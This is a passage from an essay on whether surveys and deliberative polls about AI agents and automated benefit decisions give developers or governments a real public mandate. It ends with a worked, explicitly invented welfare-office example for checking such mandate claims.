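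Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the same result as greater openness to "agent autonomy" with safeguards "such as requiring final approval". But when an agent must wait for approval of each payment, the user makes the payment decision, even if the agent plans the purchase, compares prices and fills in the form. The agent isn't making that decision autonomously, so a company could not cite this result as a mandate for an agent that pays without asking.

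Neither summary gives percentages or compares participants with a control group, so they show which way views moved but not how far, or whether they would have moved without the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers an earlier forum on AI agents, with nearly 900 participants in five countries and a control group of 1,033 people who only completed the two surveys. The lab recruited each country's sample separately and treats the event as five independent deliberations, so an overall percentage would not represent any one public.

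The information participants receive can also affect their conclusions. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the 2025 briefing materials for balance and accuracy. One of these organisations, the Collective Intelligence Project, had also advised the group of companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. A reviewer with no other part in the forum would have been more independent, although this doesn't mean the materials were biased.

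Organisers can present balanced arguments and still ask a slanted question. Meta lists the forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both presuppose that people will use agents. If the organisers had asked whether companies should offer agents for medical decisions at all, the discussions might have been different, even with equally accurate briefings. They could test this by giving each version to half of the groups.

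*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's deliberative polls, one closer to the welfare office's problem. It was held in October 2025 and concerned a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, including in jobs, health care and housing. It had 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. If these groups were simple random samples, the margin of error for the difference between participants and controls after the event would be about 9 points nationally and about 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after can reduce this uncertainty, but small changes in opinion would still be hard to detect.

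Participants can also drop out. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) describes a deliberative poll in which 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. If 60% of those 271 had supported a proposal, support among all 570 could have been anywhere from 29% to 81%. The real figure would probably fall between these extremes, but people who stay to the end may be more interested in AI than those who leave.

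### Surveys that give people no power

Even a well-designed survey leaves the decision with whoever commissioned it. Tahaei and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, where opinion surveys are on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation", below forms in which people share in decisions. Tahaei and colleagues argue that large surveys "inform" organisations without empowering the people who answer. Researchers choose the questions, interpret the results and decide which to report, and respondents may never learn what happened to their answers.

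Tahaei and colleagues applied the criticism to their own work too. Their 2023 pilot survey of 282 people in six countries followed accepted good practice, but it was only in English and gave participants no way to help interpret the answers. Participants had an email address for questions about the study, but nobody wrote. The researchers would keep surveys, and they suggest involving affected communities in choosing topics and writing questions. They add that even a perfect survey would not change who holds power.

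The Collective Intelligence Project has a reply to such criticism, although the reply doesn't address this paper. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that companies are already deploying agents and that "decisions are de facto being made" about how much freedom the agents have. Elsewhere, the organization argues that AI laboratories should not be the only ones to decide this. If nobody asks the public, developers will by default settle most of these questions according to their own views.

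This is a good argument for asking people, though the project runs such exercises and so has an interest in making it. It doesn't show that the answers authorise what a developer does next. A developer that surveys users and learns they want to approve payments is better informed than one that guesses. But if the developer can ignore the result without consequences, respondents have only given advice. The survey could even do harm if the developer used it to persuade a legislature that no law was needed.

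Replacing surveys with deliberation doesn't solve this problem. Leighninger (2026) observes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that even very well-run discussions often lead to proposals that "quietly go nowhere", while some simpler discussions do influence governments.

A survey answer may have a stronger claim to be a mandate if it is linked to someone who can act on it. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how Snohomish County, Washington, invited residents to an assembly to help decide how local government should use AI. Forty randomly selected people met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Forty people are too few for a precise estimate of county opinion, but they could write and discuss their own proposals. The county could give their work more force by explaining publicly why it accepted or rejected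 each recommendation. A welfare office could go further and announce before a survey which results would make it drop its plan.

### Checking a mandate claim

A welfare office might announce that "almost two-thirds of the public want AI to decide benefit claims". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists "something that is left out" as a component of any act of representation, and a claim like this often leaves out the conditions in the survey question.

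The (invented) survey behind the announcement took place a year ago, before the office introduced the system. It covered 1,000 adults from an online panel. They read that officials took 40 days to decide a claim and got 12% wrong, while the AI system took nine days and got 8% wrong. They also read that an official would review any refusal within two weeks if the applicant asked. Of these adults, 64% preferred the system, 26% preferred the officials and 10% were not sure. Four questions help to check the claim:

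| Question | What the records show | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered? | Online panel members, including 90 recent claimants, 41% of whom preferred the system | The office can't claim majority support among claimants |
| What did they compare? | The system and slow officials without AI | The result doesn't show that people prefer the system to officials who get advice from AI |
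| What did they assume? | Fewer mistakes, faster decisions and reviews within two weeks | The 64% applies to a system that meets these conditions |
| Do the assumptions still hold? | Officials now get 7% wrong and the system still gets 8% wrong; reviews take 11 weeks | Two of the three conditions no longer hold |

The margin of error is 3 points for the 64% but about 10 for the 90 claimants, so the claimants' true support could be anywhere from about 31% to 51%. A larger sample of claimants, rather than of the general public, would settle whether most claimants object, because the system will never assess most of the public.

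If 86% of claims are simple and the system gets 6% of these wrong, while it gets 20% of the complicated ones wrong, its overall error rate is 0.86 × 6 + 0.14 × 20, or about 8%. The survey question was accurate in giving the 8% figure, but it would have misled someone with a complicated claim about their own chance of a wrong decision.

A year ago, the office could have said that 64% of adults in an online panel preferred the system to officials, provided it was faster, made fewer mistakes and came with a quick human review. That would have been reasonable evidence for a trial under those conditions, though the survey tested only one wording and the office would still have needed legal authority to run the trial. The result no longer supports continuing to use the system. To claim public support now, the office would have to repeat the survey with current error rates and review times, add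 officials advised by AI as an option, and report claimants' answers separately.
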